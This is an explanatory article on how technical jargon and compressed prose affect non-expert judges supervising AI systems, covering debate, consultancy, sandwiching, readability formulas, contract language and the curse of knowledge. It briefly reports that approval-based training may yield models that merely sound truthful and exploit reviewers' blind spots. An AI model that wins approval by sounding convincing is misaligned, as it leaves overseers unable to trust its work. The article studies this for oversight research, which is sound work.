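# How technical jargon affects non-expert judges of AI arguments

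## What non-expert judges are asked to do

Jargon consists of the words, abbreviations and special senses of words that a specialist group knows and most outsiders do not. It matters to AI safety because several methods of training and supervising AI systems rely on non-expert judges. A non-expert judge is a person, or a weaker AI model standing in for one, who must decide a question without the knowledge needed to answer it alone. The judge reads what an AI system has written about a drug, a contract or a piece of software, and accepts or rejects it. If the text is full of unfamiliar terms, or leaves out steps that a specialist would fill in automatically, the judge may understand less of it, trust it more or less than it deserves, or get the answer wrong more often, and these effects may occur separately.

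### Why the judges know less than the system

Developers train chatbots partly on human opinion. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those scores, and training then pushes the first model towards answers that score well. This method depends on people who can tell good answers from bad ones. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if people cannot tell true outputs from false ones, training produces models that merely sound truthful.

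*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how much a person can contribute. A person can demonstrate some tasks. Others are too hard for a person to perform but easy to judge, such as a backflip by a robot with an unfamiliar body. For still harder tasks, a person cannot tell whether an answer is right even when it is explained, because the explanation is too difficult or its flaw is too subtle. Specialist judges can assess more tasks, but a system that outperforms the best specialists leaves everyone in the position of a non-expert.

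This difficulty already arises in alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) say that much of this research consists of tasks that have no clear test of success and on which people make systematic errors of judgment. They expect that training AI for human approval will leave the errors reviewers are least likely to catch, and they add that some solutions may depend on arguments no human can follow. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) suggest that the volume of AI work could also overwhelm human reviewers, long before its content exceeds expert understanding. A reviewer with a long queue has less time to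 look up a term or work out a missing step.

### Scalable oversight and its protocols

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on work they could not evaluate unaided. The term's meaning has shifted a little. Bodkin and colleagues note that a 2016 definition concerned making good use of limited human oversight, while *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) applies the term to systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI company using these methods in production, so the evidence about them comes from experiments.

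Irving and colleagues describe debate as a game between two AI systems in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The systems state opposing answers and take turns making short statements, and then a judge names the winner. In their example, one system proposes a holiday in Alaska and the other a holiday in Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge has to weigh only the point on which the exchange ends, not everything about both places.

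The debate proposal rests on the empirical claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and it requires a judge who can assess the last statement. Irving and colleagues make the theoretical case by replacing the human judge with an algorithm limited to quick computations. This algorithm can check a single answer only if the question is in the class NP, which contains problems whose solutions a computer can verify quickly. With debate and perfect play on both sides, it can judge questions in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. They present this as an analogy, and the algorithm differs from a human judge in that it always reaches a verdict on the final statement, while a person who doesn't understand the jargon in that statement can only guess.

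In consultancy, one AI system argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge decides whether to accept it. The judge may question the consultant, but there is no opponent to point out mistakes. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate, assigning the consultant the wrong answer half the time. They intended it as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which one person likewise faces one adviser of unknown reliability. In both consultancy and debate, the judge can be a person or a weaker model. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of judge. The researchers also told debaters to stay within 100 words a turn, to hold the attention of human readers. Such limits are common, and they encourage debaters to leave things out.

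Researchers use sandwiching to test such methods. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra (2021) proposed choosing a task on which a model's ability lies between those of two groups of people, then testing whether the less able group, with help, can reproduce the more able group's judgments. In Bowman and colleagues' version, the non-experts work with the model and may not consult the experts or anything the experts have written. The experts only grade the result at the end. This mimics a future in which no expert is available, while still letting researchers check the non-experts' answers. Many studies replace the experts with test questions that have known answers.

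Cotra expected vocabulary to be an obstacle. The post's suggestions for helping the weaker group include models that explain technical terms and models that explain their own behaviour in simpler language. Julian Michael explains in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that researchers often create "experts" by giving them a short story that the judge has not read. This shortcut avoids the vocabulary obstacle, because the judge lacks information but knows the words. Such studies can therefore reveal little about jargon.

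### Jargon and compressed prose

Some jargon is easy for outsiders to spot, such as "Treg", which immunologists write for regulatory T cells. Familiar words with specialized meanings are harder to notice. *Words as Gatekeepers* (Lucy, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) gives the examples of "kernel", which means different things to a programmer and an agronomist, and "bias", which can refer to a voltage, a prejudice or a statistical error. *Effect of a Clear Communication Training on Medical Residents' Use of Jargon* cites evidence that patients misunderstand "fracture" and "benign" even when they report knowing the words.

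Jargon density is the share of a text's words that are jargon for a given reader. The last part of the definition matters, because the same page may have a density of zero for a cardiologist and 15% for a patient. Researchers who cannot test every reader use word statistics instead. Lucy and colleagues score each word *t* in a field *f* by this formula:

log( P(t | f) / P(t) ) ÷ ( −log P(t, f) )

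Here P(t | f) is the probability of the word in the field's abstracts, P(t) is its probability in a large mixed collection of abstracts and Wikipedia text, and P(t, f) is the joint probability of word and field. A score of 1 means perfect association and 0 means none beyond chance; "Treg" scores about 0.35 in immunology. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) measures jargon density as the share of tokens (words or pieces of words) that score above 0.1. By this measure, more than a third of the tokens in a set of humour texts are jargon, and the most distinctive words include "contest", "entry" and "hashtag", which most readers would know. The method detects words that are typical of a field, which is only a rough guide to which words outsiders don't know.

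Compressed prose leaves out steps, linking words or context that an outsider needs, whether or not it contains jargon. Biber and Gray (2010), in *Challenging stereotypes about academic writing*, found that academic prose has fewer subordinate clauses than conversation and packs its meaning into long noun phrases. Experts can read such phrases quickly, but novices must infer how the parts relate. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, cite the headline "Squad Helps Dog Bite Victim", which has two very different readings even though every word is ordinary. They also list the omission of an optional "that" and instructions such as "calendar it" among the features that make a sentence shorter but somewhat harder to understand.

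A text can have either fault without the other. Suppose that an AI system is advising on a heart drug, and that the judge must decide whether a trial shows the drug to work in older men. One answer might read:

> The hazard ratio in men over 65 was 0.71. The investigators chose this subgroup post hoc from twenty and did not correct for multiplicity. Without that correction, at least one of twenty subgroups will often reach significance by chance, so the result should not count until a second trial repeats it.

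The argument includes all of its reasoning, so a judge who looks up "hazard ratio", "post hoc", "multiplicity" and the statistical sense of "significance" can follow it from beginning to end. For a reader who knows none of these terms, six of the fifty words, or 12%, are jargon. *Evaluating Expert-Layperson Agreement in Identifying Jargon Terms in Electronic Health Record Notes* cites research that found accurate comprehension requires familiarity with 95 to 98% of a text's words, so at most 5% can be unfamiliar.

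The same advice could also take this form:

> The drug worked in older men. One group of twenty, picked afterwards. Second trial first.

The passage contains no jargon, so a dictionary would not help. The judge has to work out who picked the group and after what, why it matters that there were twenty, and what the second trial should come before. A specialist fills in all of this from memory. An outsider might well take "the drug worked" as the main point and accept a conclusion that the rest of the passage undermines.

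### What jargon is for

It would be a mistake to conclude that AI systems should simply avoid technical terms. Jargon conveys information precisely and efficiently, as Shulman and Bullock (2020), in *Don't dumb it down*, observe, and where accuracy is urgent it can prevent costly misunderstandings. Rewriting the heart-drug passage in everyday words shows what can go missing:

> The drug seemed to help men over 65. But the researchers had compared twenty groups of patients and singled out this one only after seeing the results. Among twenty groups, at least one will often look better by luck alone, so nobody should rely on the finding until a second trial repeats it.

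This plain version is probably the best for most judges, but it is longer, at 57 words against 50, and it omits the size of the effect. A hazard ratio of 0.71 means that treated men had heart attacks at roughly 71% of the rate of untreated men, whereas "seemed to help" could describe almost any benefit. The plain version also omits that statisticians have a standard remedy which the investigators did not apply, so a judge who wanted to pursue that point would not have the term to search for.

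Jargon has an advantage over compressed prose because readers can look terms up, but they first have to notice that a word is a technical term. Readers who would search for "multiplicity" mostly don't search for "significance", because it looks like an ordinary word.

*Clarify User Expertise* (2026) describes novices who need short answers with the basic concepts explained, and experts who expect dense answers that put the conclusion first and leave jargon unexplained. An argument rewritten for an outsider may therefore take a specialist longer to check. Even for outsiders, *Ten simple rules for scientists engaging in science communication* advises against removing all jargon, partly because a well-chosen term can teach the audience something about the subject.

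### Understanding, persuasion and accuracy

Studies of jargon measure several outcomes and sometimes treat them as one. Understanding is how much of the argument the judge takes in, which researchers can test with questions about its content. Asking readers how easy the text felt measures processing fluency instead. Feeling that one understands can differ greatly from understanding, as it did for the patients who wrongly thought they knew the word "benign". Persuasion is how far the text moves the judge towards its conclusion, true or not. Accuracy is how often the verdict is right. A study that shows people only true messages can measure understanding and persuasion, but not whether jargon makes people worse at telling true from false. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, separate persuasion from accuracy by applying the same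 rhetorical device sometimes to the side that is right and sometimes to the side that is wrong.

Simple arithmetic shows why this matters. Imagine a judge who reads 100 arguments, 50 sound and 50 unsound. With plain text the judge accepts 80% of the sound ones and 60% of the unsound ones. That makes 40 correct acceptances and 20 correct rejections, so the judge is right 60% of the time. Jargon might then make the judge more trusting, or more suspicious:

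| | Sound arguments accepted | Unsound arguments accepted | Total accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 40 of 50 (80%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 70 | 60 |
| Jargon increases trust | 45 of 50 (90%) | 40 of 50 (80%) | 85 | 55 |
| Jargon reduces trust | 25 of 50 (50%) | 15 of 50 (30%) | 40 | 60 |

A change in how often arguments persuade a judge does not show that the judge's accuracy has changed. When jargon increases trust, the judge accepts more arguments and is right less often. Acceptances fall from 70 to 40 if jargon reduces trust instead, but accuracy stays the same.

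What decides accuracy here is discrimination, the judge's ability to accept sound arguments more often than unsound ones, as distinct from a general readiness to accept. The simplest measure is the gap between the two acceptance rates: 20 percentage points with plain text, 10 for the more trusting judge, and 20 again for the more suspicious one. With equal numbers of sound and unsound arguments, accuracy is 50% plus half that gap. (Researchers who approach the matter from the side of the text speak of an argument's checkability, or legibility.)

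The example assumes an equal split between sound and unsound arguments for simplicity. If 80 of the 100 arguments were sound, the judge with plain text would be right 72% of the time and the suspicious judge only 54%, even though the gap is the same. If only 20 were sound, the figures would be 48% and 66%. Whether suspicion of jargon does harm therefore depends on how reliable the AI system is, which is often what the judge is trying to find out. In training, the type of error matters as well as the total. With the equal split, the suspicious judge rewards 15 unsound arguments, compared with 30 for the plain-text judge, but also rejects half of the sound ones, so training on those verdicts gives a model less incentive to produce sound work.

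How these errors arise depends on the protocol. In a debate one side must win, so jargon cannot make the judge accept more answers overall, but it can bias the verdict for or against the side that uses it. If both sides use it equally, these biases may cancel out, though any loss of understanding remains. In consultancy there is no opponent to offset the effect, so a judge who is impressed by technical language will be more likely to accept the consultant's answer in the half of cases where it is wrong.

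## Hard words and hard sentences: readability formulas and legal contracts

Anyone who wants an AI system to write for outsiders needs a way to tell how hard a text is. Readability formulas offer a cheap one, because they estimate difficulty from features that a short program can count. Rudolf Flesch, an advocate of plain English, devised the best known, the reading-ease score:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

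A higher score means an easier text. *Jargon and Readability in Plain Language Summaries of Health Research* sorts the scores into bands. A text that scores below 30 is "very difficult" and suits postgraduates, one between 60 and 70 is "plain English", and one between 90 and 100 is "very easy" and suits an eleven-year-old. Only 35 of the study's 1,241 plain-language summaries scored 60 or more.

### What the formulas miss

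A statistician might write to a colleague, "The prior is flat, so the MAP and the ML fit are the same." The sentence has 14 words and 16 syllables, counting "ML" as two. Its Flesch reading-ease score is 206.835 − 1.015 × 14 − 84.6 × (16 ÷ 14), or about 96, which counts as "very easy".

An outsider will get almost nothing from it. The prior is what the statistician assumed about an unknown quantity before seeing the data. The ML (maximum likelihood) fit is the value that makes the observed data most probable, and the MAP (maximum a posteriori) fit is the most probable value given both the prior and the data. A flat prior treats every value as equally plausible, so only the data affect the MAP fit, which is then the same as the ML fit.

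Flesch's formula treats short words as easy, which is a reasonable guess in everyday prose because common words tend to be short. The guess is less reliable in technical writing, because specialists abbreviate the terms they use most and give technical meanings to short everyday words such as "flat" and "fit".

The formula also ignores word order. These two sentences describe the same events in the same eleven words:

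> The bank sued the owner that evicted the tenant that left.

> The tenant that the owner that the bank sued evicted left.

Both score about 80, which counts as "easy". Most people can read the first at normal speed, but the second may take several attempts because the reader has to remember the tenant and the owner until their verbs appear at the end.

A writer can even raise the score by making a text less clear. If the statistician replaces "so" with a sentence break, the score rises from 96 to about 103, and the reader loses the only sign that the second statement follows from the first. The compressed version of the heart drug advice, which includes "One group of twenty, picked afterwards", scores about 83, while the plain version that spells out the reasoning scores about 63. A developer who rewarded a model for its reading-ease score would push it towards the version more likely to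 mislead.

Published criticisms make similar points in general terms. Webb, Pellicer-Sánchez and Wang (2025), in *Lexical Coverage and Reading Comprehension Revisited*, cite Urquhart and Weir's argument that difficulty depends on a text's organization, its propositions and how its parts connect, as well as on its language. They add that different readers may find the same text easy or hard, which a single score cannot reflect. *Beyond Readability*, an experiment with medical documents, focuses on coherence, which the formulas do not measure. Different formulas can also give different results for the same text. SMOG, which counts words of three or more syllables, tends to rate health leaflets as harder than the Flesch–Kincaid grade formula does.

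A low Flesch score is still a useful warning, since long sentences full of long words are often hard to read, but a high score is weak evidence that an outsider will understand the text.

### Counting rare words

Word frequency is a better guide to how hard vocabulary is than word length. *Automatic jargon identifier for scientists engaging with the public* (Rakedzon, Segev and colleagues, 2017) introduces the De-Jargonizer, a tool built from about 250,000 BBC articles containing over 90 million words. The tool classes a word as common if it appears more than 1,000 times in the articles, mid-frequency if it appears between 50 and 1,000 times, and jargon if it appears fewer than 50 times. A text starts with 100 points and loses one point for each percentage point of jargon and half a point for each percentage point of mid-frequency words. One scientific abstract, with 27% jargon and 16% mid-frequency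 words, scores 65. The same authors' summary for the public, with 8% jargon and 20% mid-frequency words, scores 82.

Most summaries improve less than that. Rakedzon and colleagues ran the tool on 5,000 pairs of abstracts and lay summaries from two journals that ask authors to avoid acronyms and complex terminology. The average share of jargon fell only from 10% in the abstracts to 8% in the summaries in *PLOS Computational Biology*, and from 17% to 12% in *PLOS Genetics*.

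The tool flags some easy words and misses some hard ones. It counts "functionally" as jargon because that form is rare in the news, though anyone who knows "function" can work it out. It rated "fatigue" as mid-frequency in an engineering text, where the word had a technical meaning. In the statistician's sentence, "prior", "flat", "fit" and "MAP" all look like everyday words, so a frequency count might flag only "ML". Legal writing has the same problem. *Developing a contracts law keyword list (CLKL) for academic legal education* cites the observation that many typical legal terms have unrelated everyday meanings. In contract law, for instance, "consideration" is what each side gives in return for the other's promise.

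Rakedzon and colleagues checked their tool against existing word lists and earlier counts of jargon in lectures. They left it to later research to test whether its scores predict what readers understand.

### How many words a reader needs to know

A jargon count is hard to interpret without knowing how much jargon a reader can tolerate. The usual thresholds are 95% and 98% of words known. A 50-word passage can have two or three unknown words at the 95% threshold and one at 98%. The lay summaries in the two *PLOS* journals have four to six per 50 words.

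Both figures come from research on people reading English as a foreign language. In 1989 Laufer asked learners to underline the words they did not know in an academic text. Those who knew at least 95% were more likely to score 55% or higher on a comprehension test, which was the pass mark at Laufer's university. In *Lexical threshold revisited* (2010), Laufer and a colleague proposed 95% as a minimum and 98% as the optimum. They estimated that a reader needs 4,000 to 5,000 word families to reach the lower figure and 8,000 to reach the higher. (A word family is a word together with its related forms, such as "develop" and "development".)

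The 98% figure comes from Hu and Nation (2000), who studied what learners need for unassisted reading for pleasure, as *Lexical coverage in L1 and L2 viewing comprehension* notes. They replaced 0%, 5%, 10% or 20% of the words in a short story with nonsense words. To show adequate comprehension, readers had to answer at least 12 of 14 multiple-choice questions correctly and score high enough on a recall test. As Webb and colleagues recount, nobody reached that standard when 20% of the words were nonsense, few did at 10%, and fewer than half did at 5%. Even with no words replaced, only 10 of 17 readers reached it. Hu and Nation did not test a version with 98% known words, so the figure is an estimate based on the results at 95% and 100%.

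Webb and colleagues repeated the multiple-choice part of the experiment with 94 advanced learners and included a 98% version:

| Known words | Unknown words per 50 | Average score out of 14 | Readers scoring at least 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 9.7 | 23% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 10.3 | 27% |
| 98% | 1 | 11.4 | 61% |
| 100% | 0 | 12.6 | 91% |

Average scores rose gradually, and the differences between the 90%, 95% and 98% versions were not statistically significant. Among readers of those three versions, the share of known words explained only 11% of the variation in scores. The right threshold also depends on how much understanding is enough. Most readers reached 55% with five unknown words in 50, but most fell short of 85% with only two or three.

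Other studies also give little support to a sharp cut-off. *The Percentage of Words Known in a Text and Reading Comprehension* tested 661 people in eight countries and found that comprehension rose roughly in line with the percentage of words known, though it recommends 98% as a target for academic texts. *Unknown Vocabulary Density and Reading Comprehension* (2023), another replication of Hu and Nation's experiment, only partly reproduced the original results.

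There are other reasons these figures may not hold for a native speaker judging an expert's argument. A foreign learner may struggle with grammar and idiom as well as vocabulary, so a native speaker might cope with more unknown words. But a learner who doesn't know the English word for an object usually knows the object, whereas an outsider who meets "multiplicity" in a report on a drug trial knows neither the word nor the idea.

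It also matters which words are unknown. A reader can miss several details of a story and still follow the plot, but an entire argument may depend on a single term. If the one unknown word in 50 is "multiplicity", the judge may miss the reason for rejecting the trial's result, even though the text meets the 98% standard.

### Why contracts are hard to read

Word counts cannot show how much of a text's difficulty comes from its vocabulary and how much from its sentences. Contracts are useful for separating the two because they are hard in both ways. Some legal theorists say this difficulty is unavoidable because complicated ideas need complex language. Martínez, Mollica and Gibson tested that claim in *Poor Writing, Not Specialized Concepts, Drives Processing Difficulty in Legal Language* (2022).

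According to MIT News' *Objection*, the researchers began by comparing contracts totalling about 3.5 million words with film scripts, newspaper articles, academic papers and other kinds of writing. Schiess lists the five features they compared in *Readable contracts (Part 1)*, a column for lawyers: text in capitals, passive verbs, embedded clauses, words that are rare in everyday English, and words that have a more common synonym. Contracts contained more of all five, and they had more words with a more common synonym than any other genre compared, including academic writing.

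These embedded clauses sit in the middle of another clause, as in the sentence about the tenant, the owner and the bank. Linguists call this centre-embedding. In one contract, a 47-word sentence explains when a company will reduce severance payments. A 22-word definition of "Total Payments" interrupts the sentence's first clause before the verb. The researchers' clearer version finishes the rule, then defines the term separately.

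Non-lawyers then read either the original extracts or versions in which the researchers had changed particular features but not the meaning. Moving embedded clauses into their own sentences helped the most. Replacing rare words, such as "lessee" and "lessor" with "tenant" and "landlord", also helped. Passive verbs and unusual capitals are common in contracts but did not make the extracts harder to understand.

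The ranking of these features is better supported for recall than for comprehension. *What did I sign?*, a separate experiment by the same researchers, found that legal language reduced both, and that embedded clauses hurt recall more than passive verbs did. Its abstract reports no ranking for comprehension. More experienced readers understood more of the contracts overall, but legal language hindered them about as much as it did everyone else.

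According to the researchers, an embedded clause strains working memory because the reader must remember the unfinished part of the sentence while reading the inserted clause. That strain may matter less to a judge who has time to reread the text than to someone answering from memory.

Complicated rules do not force writers to embed so many clauses. In *Even Laypeople Use Legalese*, Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2024) asked 80 people with no special legal role to write about crimes and their punishments, sometimes as lawmakers drafting a law and sometimes as tour guides explaining the law to visitors. The same people used more embedded clauses when writing as lawmakers, although the content was meant to be equally complex in both tasks.

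Schiess raises a different objection to the 2022 study. Its contracts were commercial agreements between companies with lawyers, so most of the people who had to read them were trained to do so.

### Lawyers reading the same material

If training made legal language easy, lawyers would do equally well with the original and simplified versions. To find out, the researchers gave lawyers the comprehension tasks that non-lawyers had done in 2022. Scientific American's *Even Lawyers Don’t Understand Legalese, New Study Shows* reports that 105 US attorneys took part. MIT News' *Even lawyers don’t like legalese* gives the share of the content that each group recalled:

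| | Original legal language | Plain English |
|---|---|---|
| Non-lawyers | about 38% | 45–50% |
| Lawyers | about 45% | over 50% |

Non-lawyers reading plain English did at least as well as lawyers reading the original, so on this measure rewriting helped them about as much as a legal education would have. But it did not entirely close the gap between the two groups, and both forgot around half of even the plain version.

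In a second experiment, more than 100 other lawyers rated the plain versions as better written and equally enforceable, and said they would be more willing to sign them. These ratings suggest that simplifying the contracts lost little precision, though the researchers asked for opinions and did not test the contracts in court.

Ken Adams, who writes about contract drafting and sells templates and training, disputes how typical the extracts were. His *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese* examines one pair of extracts that the researchers published. The "legalese" version contains "scienter", a legal term for knowledge of wrongdoing. Adams found that word in only 13 of the contracts filed with the US securities regulator over 60 days, compared with 3,742 for "negligence". If the other extracts were similar, the study may exaggerate how much plain words would improve an ordinary contract.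 But Adams's objection concerns vocabulary and does little to weaken the finding about embedded clauses.

### Glossary or rewrite

A glossary can help with words such as "lessee" and "scienter", which readers will recognize as unfamiliar and can look up. Replacing such a word with an ordinary equivalent, where one exists, saves them the trouble. Law Gazette's example is "from the start" for "ab initio". Some terms have no safe substitute, but there may be few of them. Schiess cites a study of a standard property-sale contract in which courts had interpreted or defined only 3% of the words.

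Technical arguments are likely to need more definitions than contracts. "Tenant" can replace "lessee" because most readers know what a tenant is, but no everyday word means the same as "MAP". The glossary also has to cover familiar words with special meanings, such as "flat" and "consideration", and the text should mark them.

Sentences with embedded clauses need rewriting. The one about the tenant, the owner and the bank uses only familiar words, so definitions would not make it easier. Definitions can even make a sentence harder to read if the writer puts them in brackets in the middle of it, as the contract did with "Total Payments". They do less harm in a separate sentence or list.

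*Beyond Readability* compared the two remedies by giving readers medical documents either with a dictionary or rewritten to be more coherent. Readers recalled more from the rewritten version of a doctor's visit notes, but it was 1,219 words long, up from 326. For a document about a clinical trial, the rewrite raised median recall only from 9 to 10.5 statements, and readers made as many errors as with the original.

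The statistician's sentence needs both remedies. Defining its five technical words would tell an outsider what it claims, but not why the "so" is justified. The writer also has to explain that a value's final probability is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability it gives to the data. If every value has the same prior probability, the value that gives the data the highest probability also has the highest final probability.

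## Why experts and AI models write densely

Experts often leave out definitions and steps that outsiders need, usually without meaning to. Psychologists attribute this to how practice reorganizes memory and makes it harder to imagine not knowing something. AI models also write densely, perhaps because much of their training now rewards correct answers whether or not a person can follow them.

### Chunks and labels

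A chess master who looks at a board for five seconds can rebuild most of the position from memory. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot discovered this, and Chase and Simon (1973) repeated the test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner in *Perception in Chess*. They used positions of 24 to 26 pieces from the middle of real games. On the first attempt, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the researchers scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

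Chase and Simon concluded that the chess master does not have a better memory in general. People can hold only about five items in short-term memory, but for a master one item can be a chunk, a familiar group of four or five pieces, so five items can cover 20 pieces or more. Chase and Simon suggest that short-term memory holds only a label for each chunk, which the player uses to retrieve the pieces from long-term memory. They tested just one master, and a later study, *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, found that skilled players keep a small advantage even on random boards. Their advantage on real positions is much larger, so this still fits the chunk explanation.

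A technical term is a similar kind of label, although Chase and Simon did not study writing. A statistician who sees "multiplicity" recalls the whole argument against trusting one subgroup out of twenty, but an outsider can't get that argument from the word.

Missing context can cause the same trouble even when every word is ordinary. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) reprints a passage from a 1972 experiment. The passage describes arranging things into groups, going elsewhere if facilities are lacking, and not doing too many things at once. Most people remember little of it, but those who know in advance that it is about laundry remember the main steps in order. A writer with laundry in mind could easily reread the passage without noticing that anything is missing.

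### Experts and novices see different problems

Experts also classify problems differently from novices. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, gave 24 textbook problems to eight advanced doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a term of mechanics. Both groups sorted the problems by how they would solve them, without pencil or paper, and made between eight and nine piles on average. The undergraduates grouped problems by the objects and words in the question, such as blocks on inclined planes. The doctoral students grouped them by the physical law behind the solution, such as conservation of energy, even when the problems looked nothing alike.

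For a second test, the researchers wrote 20 problems that varied the objects and the laws separately. One student who had taken a single mechanics course labelled two of them "Conservation of Energy" because the questions mentioned energy, but the main principle in both was conservation of momentum. The student knew the term but misapplied it, an error that a glossary might not have prevented.

Suppose an expert has to explain how fast a block is moving after it slides from rest down a frictionless ramp five metres high. The expert might think it enough to write, "By energy conservation, about 10 metres a second." This skips several steps. At the top, the block has energy *mgh* because of its height, where *m* is its mass, *g* the strength of gravity and *h* the height. Without friction, all of this becomes energy of motion, ½*mv*², where *v* is the speed. The mass cancels, leaving *v* =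 √(2*gh*), so the speed doesn't depend on the ramp's steepness. A beginner who thinks of this as a ramp problem will expect the steepness to matter, and may reject the correct answer because the expert didn't mention steepness.

Experts cannot always supply the missing steps. Chase and Simon point out that a chess player takes in a board too quickly to describe the process accurately. Larrick and Feiler add that as a skill becomes automatic, people lose awareness of how to break it into steps. In a study they describe, trainee doctors diagnosed skin diseases more accurately if they read a list of the visible signs before seeing a photograph, while dermatologists and family doctors did worse with the list. The step-by-step account a beginner needs may not match how an expert reaches a judgment.

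### The curse of knowledge

People who know something tend to overestimate how many others know it, or how easily others will learn it. This is called the curse of knowledge. In 1999 Pamela Hinds asked people to predict how long a beginner would take to learn simple tasks on a mobile phone, such as saving and erasing a voicemail message. According to OpenSesame, a training company, the more expert people were, the more they underestimated the time. A writer who underestimates how long an idea takes to learn will probably also explain it too briefly, though the experiment didn't test writing.

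In *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, Tullis and Feder (2022) tested whether learning answers makes people worse at predicting what others know. In their first experiment, 131 students went through the same 40 trivia questions three times. Each time, they answered each question, saw the correct answer, and estimated what percentage of other students would know it without studying it. By the third round, they had become modestly worse at estimating how many students would know the answers on average and at telling which questions others would find hard.

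The second change may be more serious for writers. A writer who overestimates what readers know by the same amount everywhere can compensate by explaining more throughout, but one who cannot tell which points readers will find hard may define "hazard ratio" and leave "significance" unexplained.

People can tell that a question is hard when they struggle with it. Tullis and Feder argue that once people know every answer, their own experience no longer helps them tell hard questions from easy ones. The students relied on that experience less as they learned, but they had nothing better to use instead. In a later experiment, reducing this reliance further did not improve estimates of difficulty. Tullis and Feder also cite studies in which warnings, rewards and penalties failed to remove the bias.

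The psychologist Steven Pinker considers the curse of knowledge a key cause of bad writing. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Curse of Knowledge* describes his example, a sentence about the "rabbit illusion", in which taps on the wrist and then the elbow feel like something hopping up the arm. The sentence used jargon such as "stimulus" and "poststimulus event". Pinker argued that readers who can picture the taps can check the claim by asking whether something else might explain the illusion, while readers who have only the abstract terms cannot.

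An expert's feeling that a passage is clear is poor evidence that an outsider can follow it. The expert may not notice a missing step, and may misjudge which of the remaining steps are hard. Asking an outsider to read the passage and explain its argument is a better test than asking the expert to imagine how an outsider would read it.

### Dense features in AI-generated text

AI models can pick up experts' habits from their training texts, but Clark and colleagues suspect that later stages of training make the models' prose denser still. The researchers studied 14 models. Nine were at or near the frontier: Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol from OpenAI, and the open-weight models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The other five were small open models (two versions of Llama 3.1 and three of Olmo 3).

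The researchers collected text in three settings. For chat, 12 of the 14 models each held ten conversations with another model playing the user, on everyday topics such as learning the guitar. For coding, the nine larger models looked for bugs in five software projects and discussed the fixes with a simulated owner. For essays, every model wrote ten responses to each of seven school assignments, 980 in total.

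Clark and colleagues then counted features that earlier research had linked to difficulty in reading. Most of these features also save words:

| Feature | Example from a model | Possible difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Object relative clause without "that" | "behaviour the old code never reached" | Nothing marks the start of the new clause |
| Verb made from a noun | "cushions price spikes" | The reader may first take the verb for a noun |
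| Inanimate subject with a verb that normally needs a living one | "the worksheet hoped to teach" | The literal meaning makes no sense |
| Three or more stacked nouns | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | The reader must work out which noun modifies which |
| Long distance between related words | "Has the building had water, mold, structural, or insurance claims?" | The reader must wait for "claims" to complete "had" |
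| Word pair that never occurs in a reference collection | "verified red" | The combination is unfamiliar |
| Words that are hard to predict from the two before them | "not really a gear trap" | The reader cannot anticipate what comes next |

None of these phrases is a serious obstacle on its own. *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why* (Physics arXiv Blog, 2026) says that one such flourish can be refreshing, but a continuous stream of them is tiresome.

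The researchers compared the models' writing with film and television subtitles for chat, posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange for coding, and 2,934 highly rated essays by US school students. All nine larger models paired inanimate subjects with verbs for living things more often than the human writers did, and used more rare word combinations. Most also put related words further apart, used more stacked nouns and, in chat, used more object relative clauses without "that".

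The comparison is weaker for inanimate subjects and rare word pairs than for the other features. The researchers did not score the subtitles or the Stack Exchange posts for inanimate subjects. They also used both collections to decide which word pairs were rare, so they could not use them as a human baseline for that measure. The human evidence on both features therefore comes mainly from the essays by school students, who may use fewer unusual word combinations than adult professionals.

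### Separating wording from content

A model's sentences might also be unusual because their content is unusual. To test this, Clark and colleagues used a translation model to translate each sentence into Japanese and back into English, which should keep the content but change the wording. For example, "behaviour the old code never reached" might come back as "behaviour that the old code did not reach". If a feature of the writing becomes rarer after translation, a more ordinary wording was available and the model that wrote the original did not use it.

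In all three settings, almost all the larger models used more rare word pairs and less predictable wording than the round-trip versions. For the most part, they also used more verbs made from nouns, inanimate subjects, and object relative clauses without "that". They generally used fewer of these clauses with "that", which suggests that they tended to leave out the optional word. Stacked nouns and long distances between related words were also more common in the models' chat and coding responses, but mostly not in their essays.

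Machine translation tends to replace unusual phrasing with common phrasing whoever wrote the original, so an inventive human author's prose might change in the same way. But translating into another language and back had little or no effect on the rare word pairs in text from the Llama models and the base version of Olmo, so the results do show a difference between those models and the larger ones.

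Training may be part of the cause. The three versions of Olmo are the same size, but the base version was trained only to predict text, the second was also trained to follow instructions, and the third was trained to reason through problems. The effects on word pairs and predictability grew from each version to the next, and in the reasoning version they were as large as in the frontier models. Size cannot explain this growth, though the evidence comes from only one family of models.

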